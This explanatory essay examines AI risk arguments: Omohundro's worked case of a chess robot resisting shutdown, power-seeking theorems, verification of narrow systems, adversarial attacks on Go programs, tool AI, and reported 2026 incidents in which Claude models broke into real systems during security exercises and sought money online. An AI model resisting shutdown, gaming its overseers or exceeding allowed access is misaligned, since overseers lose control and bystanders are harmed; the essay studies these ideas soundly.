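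The following figures are illustrative, since Omohundro gave none. Suppose the robot wins 60% of its games and will play ten tonight, after which its owner plans to switch it off for good. If it stayed on, it would play another 1,000 games and win 600. Interfering with the switch would take the time of five of tonight's games.

| Choice | Expected wins tonight | Expected wins later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
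| Allow the shutdown | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Try to prevent it, with a 50% chance of success | 3 | 300 | 303 |
| Try to prevent it, with a 1% chance of success | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Try to prevent it, with a 0.1% chance of success | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The robot breaks even at a 0.5% chance of success and interferes if its chance is any better. This result depends on the large number of future games at stake, not on any fear of death. The robot has a similar reason to get money or computing power. If a faster processor raised its win rate from 60% to 70%, it would win 100 more of the next 1,000 games, and its utility function doesn't consider who owns the processor.

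The result depends on several assumptions, and the same figures show what happens without each of them.

- The robot must have a model of shutdown. If it doesn't know about the switch, it expects the 600 later wins whatever it does, so its totals are 606 for playing on and 603 for tampering. It plays on.
- Some of its actions must affect the shutdown. If none do, tampering costs three wins and gains nothing.
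- It must value future games. A robot that counts only tonight's wins compares six with three, and leaves the switch alone.
- Its utility function must leave out whatever would make the interference a bad idea. If tampering carried a penalty equal to 1,000 wins, the total of 303 would become −697.

Omohundro expected repairs such as a penalty for touching the switch to fail in a powerful system, because it would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. The penalty does not cover persuading the owner to leave the switch alone, or paying somebody else to guard it. Any method that the penalty does not cover, and that takes the same time, is worth trying if its chance of success is above 0.5%.

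In 2016, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different solution in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, so Russell would instead give it the goal of achieving whatever people value and leave it uncertain what that is. Suppose such a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan will gain its owner 10 points and a 40% chance that it will lose them 10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner will stop only a harmful plan, it expects 6 points, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that its plan is good. If the owner also sometimes stops good plans by mistake, a robot that is certain expects to do better without the switch.

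Russell's proposal would change the machine's goal but leave the machine general. Omohundro also wanted better goals, along with laws and enforcement suited to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) answered "Of course not!" to the question of whether his argument meant nobody should build autonomous systems.

### A chess program that can only play chess

The argument can also fail because the machine's domain is too small. Suppose the robot can only make legal chess moves. It would still score higher with 600 more wins, and it can predict that its owner will switch it off at midnight, but no chess move affects the switch. It will win no games after midnight whatever moves it makes, so it can raise its score only by playing good chess until then. Resisting shutdown therefore plays no part in its choice of moves, although its goal is as narrow as before.

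This result has one gap. Suppose the owner goes to bed after an easy defeat but will play ten more games if the current one is close. A crushing move gives the robot a 90% chance of winning now and no later games, for an expected total of 0.9 wins. A weaker move gives it a 50% chance now and six expected wins later, for a total of 6.5. A robot that could predict this would play the weaker move to stay switched on. Restricting a machine's actions is therefore not quite enough if the machine can predict how the people watching it will react and its goal covers what happens long afterwards. Neither is true of an ordinary chess program, which represents only positions on a board and tries only to win the current game.

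Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, makes a more general objection. Programmers define a search space, the set of possibilities a program can consider, and the program's goal has meaning only within that space. A chess program's search space is the game of chess. More computing power would let it look further ahead in the game, but it could not "step outside" to attack a grandmaster, because its search space contains no such action. On this view, what Omohundro claims about chess programs is impossible by definition.

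The reply is that Omohundro's argument concerns systems whose search space includes the world. In the Memphis talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to achieve its goal, and assumed that it could reason about the future effects of those actions. The Utrecht post says this reply begs the question, because a chess player that can act beyond chess might of course find harmful actions. If engineers taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, they should not be surprised if it killed its opponent.

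By this point the two sides largely agree about how machines work, including that a program confined to the board is harmless in this respect and that one able to act freely in the world might not be. The Utrecht objection is right about chess software, and Omohundro invited it by using a chess robot as his example and by telling his audience that the argument covered every system discussed at the conference once it became powerful enough. The post's doubt that anyone could build a manageable search space as broad as human thought is less convincing, because a modern agent with a web browser has an enormous range of possible actions that nobody had to list in advance.

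### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Other researchers later tried to prove parts of Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that cares about what happens in some of them and is indifferent to the rest. Taking resources from a region it is indifferent to can never reduce the agent's options elsewhere, and may add to them. So if the agent can take those resources without a net loss of resources, it has no reason not to, and often has a reason to do so. It trades with others only while trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that the theorems would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model lets the agent act in any region from the start, provided it has the necessary resources, so it cannot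 show that a system with a small domain would break out of that domain.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), contains a better-known result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to a new state with some probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions when the states and actions stay the same.

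They first defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R is a reward function, and V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in s can collect under R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between staying put and moving permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. The extra option is therefore useful on average, even before anyone knows what the goal will be.

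The main theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. In a small example, the agent is at a fork. One path leads to a state called Off, which the agent can never leave, and the other leads to a choice between two permanent states, A and B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Off has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 100 permanent states, Off would have the highest reward in only 1% of the orders.

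Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, while staying on leaves many outcomes open. They applied the result to Pac-Man. When moving one way would get the player killed by a ghost and moving other ways leads to thousands of possible outcomes, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

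In the theorem's model, shutdown avoidance follows from counting, which answers the complaint that only someone who imagines machines as people would expect it. The result holds for rearrangements of any reward function, including complicated ones, so simple goals are not especially dangerous in this respect, though the paperclip story can suggest that they are.

"Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but engineers do not choose goals at random. Someone who wants a machine to stop on command will look for one of the exceptional reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that such functions may be hard to specify. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems rarely learn optimal behaviour. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would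 gather resources at other people's expense.

The theorem also takes the environment as given, including its possible states. For a chess program, those states are positions on the board, and none of them represents the owner's switch. Keeping options open therefore means something like keeping its pieces mobile.

Later work has widened the result without removing the main doubt. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided someone could redirect them from one goal to another. Their extension still describes a tendency across possible goals rather than a fact about any particular agent. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has also argued that trained systems do not, in general, aim at the reward used to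 train them.

Philosophers disagree about how well instrumental convergence predicts what AI systems will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of it strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea but concludes that it has limited use in predicting behaviour, except perhaps for agents with a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That exception matters here because systems with a narrow domain are among the least likely to have such a chance.

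### Goertzel's case for open-ended minds

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also objects to machines with a single fixed goal, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, treat the dangers of reward maximisers as dangers of AI in general. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, but Goertzel takes this as a reason not to build machines around such explicit commands. A system could instead absorb complicated human values through long contact with people.

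Goertzel took the alternative from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who call it open-ended intelligence. On their account, a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier form as it interacts with a changing world, so its goals develop with it and it does not maximise a fixed quantity. Goertzel also had a practical objection to arguments about the range of all possible minds. The machines people build will not be random picks from that range, because people will teach and use them from the beginning. When Bostrom wrote that a "wide range" of goals leads to the same subgoals, Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of goals or 0.01%.

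Goertzel still sees some risk in open-ended minds. He concluded in 2015 that the dangers do not "loom so large" once people see intelligence in this way, and that the future is uncertain. In the same review he agreed that an AI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably end up with different ones. He later took a similar position in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, telling the podcast host Liron Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even from a bad start, but that he had not yet convinced himself of this. He also agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that a much less capable AI could do so if someone connected it to the wrong weapons.

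The claim is that open-ended minds avoid one danger, that of a powerful machine locked into a foolish goal. That seems correct, but Bostrom valued the fact that a machine that protects its goals will keep a good one. An open-ended machine loses that protection and may outgrow its concern for people along with its other goals.

Staying switched on is also useful to a mind whose only lasting tendency is to keep developing, so Omohundro's reasoning does not obviously need a fixed goal. But he also argued that self-improving machines would end up with fixed goals. He reasoned that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and that a self-improving machine would remove such inconsistencies from itself. This argument does not establish that the machine would have a long-range goal, because a machine whose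 preferences concern only its current game is consistent without one.

Goertzel's own argument about competition creates a more serious difficulty. He suggested that machines attached to a fixed goal would lose to rivals that were free to create the most powerful successors they could, however different from themselves. If so, open-ended machines might come to dominate because they are good at producing powerful successors, and competition would not favour the ones that care about people. Goertzel thought such a simple contest unlikely, but his argument gives no reason to expect the winners to be safe.

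### The 2026 security incidents

Current AI agents only partly fit these theories. They have broad knowledge and can act through computers, but nobody has given them a single permanent goal like that of Omohundro's robot. Each user gives them a new task, and they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is closer to what Goertzel had in mind.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a report on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because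 the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. After further tests, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly.

One test used Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. Researchers returned it to a point just before it committed to a harmful plan and added evidence that the systems around it were real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. When researchers told it outright that it was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, though in some runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about the limits of the task quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing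 it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed.

This is good evidence for the central part of the early warnings. The goal of the exercise was small, and a system with broad abilities looked for ways to achieve it that its developers had not intended. At one point Mythos 5 looked online for money to pay for something its plan required, as the chess robot might, though on a smaller scale. The case also fits Wiener's warning, because the written task did not specify which systems were off limits, and people discovered the damage long after the machine had finished.

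The evidence for Omohundro's other predictions is much weaker. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no cooperation between models. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. One ended its attack after it identified its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the situation. A robot that maximised completed exercises, as the chess robot maximises wins, would not have stopped. The setting was also unusual, because the exercises required hacking and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR, a research organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

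If the same set-up error had connected Deep Blue to the internet, it would have gone on choosing chess moves, because it had no way to represent another computer or act on one. The Claude models had the knowledge and the means to do so, so only the barrier and their own judgement could keep them within the exercise, and both failed.

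## Why a narrow domain makes safety easier to establish

There are several reasons to trust narrow systems, and a system can have some of these advantages without the rest. One is that a narrow system may be unable to act outside its domain, as Deep Blue could only play chess. An aircraft warning system takes so few measurements that a computer can prove how it will respond to whole ranges of them. Nobody can do that for software that reads breast scans, but researchers can count its mistakes. Programs that can only play Go, and play it better than any human, still lose to a trick that a person can learn.

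### From the toaster to the general machine

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, whose designer pictures a slice of bread and works out what the heating element will do to it. Nothing inside the toaster represents the purpose of making toast, so a cloth put in it may catch fire. Engineers plan nuclear reactors in much the same way, by listing the valves and computers that might fail and designing the reactor so that no failure on the list becomes a catastrophe.

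Deep Blue's programmers could not list a good move for every chess position because there are far too many positions. A program that played from a list of their own best moves would also have played no better than they did. They therefore gave up predicting individual moves, but they could still predict, with good reason, that the moves would tend to lead to positions that count as wins under the rules of chess.

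A general system would have to act well in thousands of settings, including some that no human has ever encountered. Its makers could not list them all, and they would have nothing like the rules of chess to define a good result. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the makers would need a specification like "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This works only if the system itself predicts the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do. Nobody could check the system's behaviour in every setting, so an inspector would have to verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the makers' position to that of an engineer who has no idea how a new aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe.

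The argument seems right about general systems, but narrow ones are harder to check than it implies. Deep Blue's programmers could not check its behaviour in every position either, but they did not need to, because even the worst move could only lose a game of chess.

### What a narrow domain takes away

The designers of a narrow system have fewer situations to foresee. The number may still be enormous, as it is in chess, so it matters more whether they can describe the situations compactly, in terms an engineer can use in calculations. "Any aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" covers infinitely many cases and gives the engineer a range of distances to calculate with, while "anything a user might type" is just as short but provides nothing comparable.

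It is also easier to write down what a narrow system should do. The rules of Go settle who won, and a biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious patch on a scan was cancer. There is no such test for a chat model's answer to someone who asks whether to leave a job.

Most narrow systems have learned nothing about people, including the people who supervise them. Software trained only on breast scans cannot detect that it is being tested, so it will treat a given scan the same way in a trial and in a clinic. General models can now often detect testing, which makes their good results harder to trust. The scan software also cannot persuade a doctor to ignore a warning or plan ways to avoid being switched off. These advantages depend on what a system has learned, not on its job, so a shop's returns assistant that runs on a general-purpose model lacks them.

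A small set of possible actions limits the kinds of harm a system can do, but not how serious the harm is. An aircraft warning system whose only outputs are "turn left", "turn right" and "carry on" cannot move money out of a bank account, but it could still cause a mid-air collision.

When every output is either right or wrong, people can count the errors. They can compare the error rate with that of human experts, check whether it is higher for some groups of patients than for others, and see whether a new version lowers it.

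A driverless car has only some of these advantages. It can do little except steer, brake and accelerate, but it works on open streets and has to predict what pedestrians will do. Its makers cannot list every situation, so they have to base much of the case for its safety on crash counts.

### Proving what an aircraft warning system will do

The best-known example of a proof about a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers tried replacing the table with neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. The networks also gave advice for points between the table's entries, and nobody had checked that advice. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests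 can rule out a bad answer between the tested cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks never give certain bad answers. ACAS Xu uses seven facts: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers limited the last two to nine and five possible values and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five facts as inputs. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes in six layers between its inputs and outputs.

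One of the requirements was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They then used a program, also called Reluplex, to search for any input within those limits for which "clear of conflict" had the lowest score. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for every case in the range, including untested ones.

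The difficulty comes from the nodes, each of which adds up weighted values from the layer before and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If we knew which nodes were passing on zero, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 nodes with two possible states each give about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far too many for the solver to try.

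A tiny network, adapted from one in the *Reluplex* paper, shows how a solver can avoid most of this work. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two nodes, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The output is the sum of the two nodes' values. Can the output ever reach 1.5?

1. Suppose *x* is zero or more. The second node must then pass on zero, so the solver does not need to consider its other state. The output equals *x*, which is at most 1, so it cannot reach 1.5.
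2. Suppose *x* is zero or less. Now the first node must pass on zero and the output equals −*x*, which is again at most 1.
3. Every possible input falls under one of these cases, and neither allows an output of 1.5. This is a proof, and it did not require testing a single value of *x*.

Reluplex does the same on a larger scale. It starts with trial values that break some of the rules and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a node, checking its two states separately, only after several repairs to that node have failed. Each split narrows the range of values that other nodes can take, which often settles their states too. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split about 10% of the nodes, all the others were settled.

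The table gives five of the ten requirements they tested.

| Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
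| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not settled |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

A solver can show that a network violates a written requirement, but people have to decide which of the two to change. When 35 networks violated the second requirement, the researchers judged them acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. When a network violated the last requirement, the researchers decided that the network was wrong and needed retraining.

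The proofs also don't show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. At the speeds in the head-on example, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the requirement is only a minimal check that the advice is sensible. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that aircraft following the advice would miss each other. Their program also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and although it checked the accumulated error, its results fell slightly short of a strict mathematical guarantee.

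### Why the method does not reach frontier models

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017, and researchers compare them every year in a public competition. It had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven teams and 24 main sets in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the requirement about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to settle. Two developers built one of the three tools in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so that tool was largely the work of a general-purpose model.

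Larger networks remain much harder to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, and the biggest language models have hundreds of billions. Even with image classifiers of moderate size, the winning tool settled only 38 of 60 problems, though the set included many deliberately hard ones. The fourth-place tool also gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

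Defining what to verify is probably a bigger obstacle than size. Researchers typically check whether any tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph could change an image classifier's label for it. This is useful, but it falls far short of checking that the classifier recognises every pedestrian, because nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" as a set of inequalities about pixels. ACAS Xu's developers could define "straight ahead and approaching" because the system's inputs were already distances, angles and speeds.

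Language makes this problem worse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 pieces. A method that doesn't look inside the model might have to try them all. Proof can still be possible when there are too many inputs to try, as it is for ACAS Xu, which has infinitely many. But the solver needs some structure in the inputs that lets it handle many of them together, and the set of all texts a user might write has very little.

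Researchers have proved some properties of small language classifiers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves classifiers that sort sentences into two classes, for instance by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Each classifier has about 4,000 adjustable numbers. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving the required behaviour in 418 and finding a violation in the other 662. But the proofs cover only the classifier, not the separate language model that first turns each sentence into the numbers the classifier receives.

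*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) goes further into a language model itself, but lists substantial limitations. At the scale of GPT-2, a model released in 2019, it verified a single skill, closing a quotation correctly. It verified a specially constructed version of the mechanism, not the one in the original model, and the result held only for a declared range of prompts. The researchers found a counterexample outside that range. Even if solvers became fast enough for the largest models, somebody would still have to specify what "not harmful" means for every possible conversation, the difficulty Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.

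### Counting errors in breast screening and on the road

Most useful narrow systems are also too complicated to be proved safe, so the evidence for their safety comes from counting outcomes. The best example so far is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's scan, as usual. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate risk, two read those with high risk, and the software supported their decisions.

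The trial had to be large because few women who attend screening have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and those working without it found 5.1. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so at that stage the trial showed only that the software had not made detection worse. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

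Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, again without increasing false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the software group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interim analysis had found a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, according to the medical news service ecancer (January 2026).

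This is strong evidence, because the women were randomly assigned to a procedure and the researchers could later see which cancers each procedure had missed. But it applies only to software and radiologists working together, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also took place in one country and does not show how many lives the software saved. The number of cancers that appear between screenings matters so much because some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm.

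Driverless taxis have a long record too, though nobody has randomly assigned journeys to human and computer drivers. Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same areas, using data up to January 2025 (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025). Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, although this estimate is less certain because such crashes are rare.

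Differences this large are hard to explain away, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Waymo employees carried out the study. The human figures come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many. The mileage is also too small to show much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one over the same distance. The results cover only the software, cities and kinds of road in the data, so Waymo has to keep counting crashes as it changes any of them.

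### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

An error rate describes performance under the conditions of the test. The women in the Swedish trial were not trying to fool the software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the contrasting example of a machine that scans airline luggage for weapons. It might recognise nearly every pistol in ordinary bags and still be useless against a smuggler who has found a shape that hides a pistol from the machine when the two are packed together.

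*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, even though Go seems an ideal domain for building a system without such weaknesses. The rules are short and complete, the program can only place stones, and it becomes strong by playing millions of games against an opponent that is trying to beat it. The researchers trained a second program specifically to find KataGo's mistakes, and it won without playing well in the ordinary sense. In its most effective attack, it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape.

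More computing power did not remove the weakness, as the attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Other programs therefore shared the flaw, and their wins against strong players had not revealed it.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

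These results show that narrow systems are not automatically robust. If anything, they suggest that general systems would be harder to defend, because Tseng and colleagues chose Go as a favourable case and the defences still failed. The worst outcome was a lost game, so the results do not show that Go programs are dangerous. A similar flaw would matter much more in a luggage scanner or a weapons system, where the domain is just as narrow but the output controls something important.

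A proof can rule out failures that a good average leaves possible. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to the inputs of one ACAS Xu network could alter its advice. For one starting point, the solver found a change that did so when each input could shift by up to 0.05 on the network's scale. At 0.025 it proved that no such change existed, so an attacker limited to shifts of that size could not alter the advice from that starting point. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a superhuman Go program. The rules of Go define a win exactly, but they provide no short description of a good move that a solver could check in every position.

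### Safety that comes from the way a tool is built

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a July preprint about policing, attributes much of the advantage of narrow tools to the work of making them. To build a program that matches faces, a developer has to define the task, collect labelled examples, decide what counts as an error and measure the error rate. The developer can then break that rate down by ethnicity, sex or age, and look in the training data for the cause of any difference. Developers do much of this work simply to make the tool function, whether or not they think of it as safety work.

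Evidence about narrow tools also accumulates. If two police forces use software for the same task, a study of one force's software is evidence about the other's. And narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so few enough reach the public that regulators and independent auditors can keep up.

With a general-purpose model, a police force can skip all this. The same model can summarise a witness statement or rank reports by urgency, and each new use requires only a written instruction. Nobody has to define a correct summary before officers start reading summaries, and the force can choose whether to add safety checks later. A summary is also harder to check than a score. An officer can weigh a face-matching score against other evidence, but to find an important omission in a summary they may have to read the original documents, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

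The argument about construction is persuasive, but it has limits. The high cost of building narrow tools is only an accidental protection, and it will weaken as AI coding agents make them cheaper to build. A careless developer can also choose poor data or the wrong measure of success, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow systems have a bad record in parts of criminal justice. A general model's work is also not always hard to score. If a police force used one only to sort reports into five categories, it could count the errors against labelled examples, much as it would with a purpose-built classifier. Relins and Birks would still class that tool as general-purpose AI, because they think the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper". That rule is reasonable for hidden biases and for what the model might do outside the task, but it seems too strict when applied to whether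 anyone can measure the tool's accuracy.

They want police forces to pause the operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on particular policing tasks and gathered enough evidence. More broadly, they say an agency should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. They expect that these will often be unavailable because the task is too new or the cost too high. The agency should then record why it chose a general model, to ensure that the job requires one and that it wasn't chosen merely for convenience.

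## The dispute over AI that advises but does not act

Limiting a system to a narrow domain makes it easier to check, but rules out much of what people want from AI, such as a plan that draws on medicine, law and engineering at once. In 2011 and 2012, a few writers discussed limiting a system's autonomy instead. Such a system, usually called tool AI, could know about any subject but would only give people information or plans, leaving them to act.

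### Karnofsky's Google Maps

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a published exchange that contains the first detailed version of the tool AI proposal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, was assessing the Singularity Institute in 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked there on how to give a superintelligent machine goals that are good for people. Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, who took its warnings seriously. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call.

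Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the program scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ask it to avoid a certain road or ignore the suggested route, and the program never drives the car. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way. He repeated the example in a public critique of the institute in 2012, which a reader reposted in parts. In the part on tools, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complains that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

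In one of the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the idea as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. The following explanation of how it works uses an invented example in which a town council asks how to reduce flood damage.

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it. The council's might be the value of the damage prevented minus the cost.
2. It starts to go through a fixed list of all possible actions. Suppose there are only three: build a wall, restore a marsh, or move the houses.
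3. For each action, a prediction function uses a fixed body of data to work out what would happen. It might predict that the wall would prevent £50 million of damage and cost £30 million.
4. The utility function turns each predicted outcome into a number. The wall scores 20, and suppose the marsh scores 25 and moving the houses scores 10.
5. Whenever a score beats the best one so far, the program stores that action as the new leader. At the end of the list the leader is the marsh.
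6. The program reports the leading action. It breaks the plan into parts and shows what it predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

An agent could use the same first five steps and then carry out the leading action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose between reporting and acting in nearly all existing software, because the calculation and the action are separate steps. The program maximises a number only within its own calculation. Its scores do not depend on whether the council takes the advice, so it would gain nothing from the tactics of Omohundro's chess robot, which resisted shutdown to win more games.

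Karnofsky called such a program enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried that somebody would use it to take over the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people keep him or her in check. His proposal therefore addressed loss of control but left misuse as a serious problem.

### Tallinn's two objections

Tallinn worried mainly about the prediction function, which he thought could hide almost any danger. He asked what would stop the program, if given an extremely hard question, from seizing more computing power to answer it. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only a calculation on fixed data, and that any program that compares actions must be able to estimate their effects without performing them. This is a good answer for the program he sketched, because it contains no code for acquiring hardware.

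This answer is weaker for the systems that developers went on to build. Karnofsky expected people to work out how the human mind makes predictions and program that method into a computer. He accepted that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error, because programmers can simulate the whole game, but he thought a general system would need a perfect simulation of the world to learn this way. Neural networks have since learned to write, translate and program from large collections of data, without anyone first working out what general intelligence consists of. The pseudocode is reassuring largely because a person can read each line. A chat model has no separate lines for understanding the request, predicting outcomes and reporting them, because it uses the same weights for all three.

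Tallinn also pointed out that somebody could add a short "master program" that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next step and carries it out. In his example, the master program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy to add, but he did not expect sensible developers to do so while it was unsafe.

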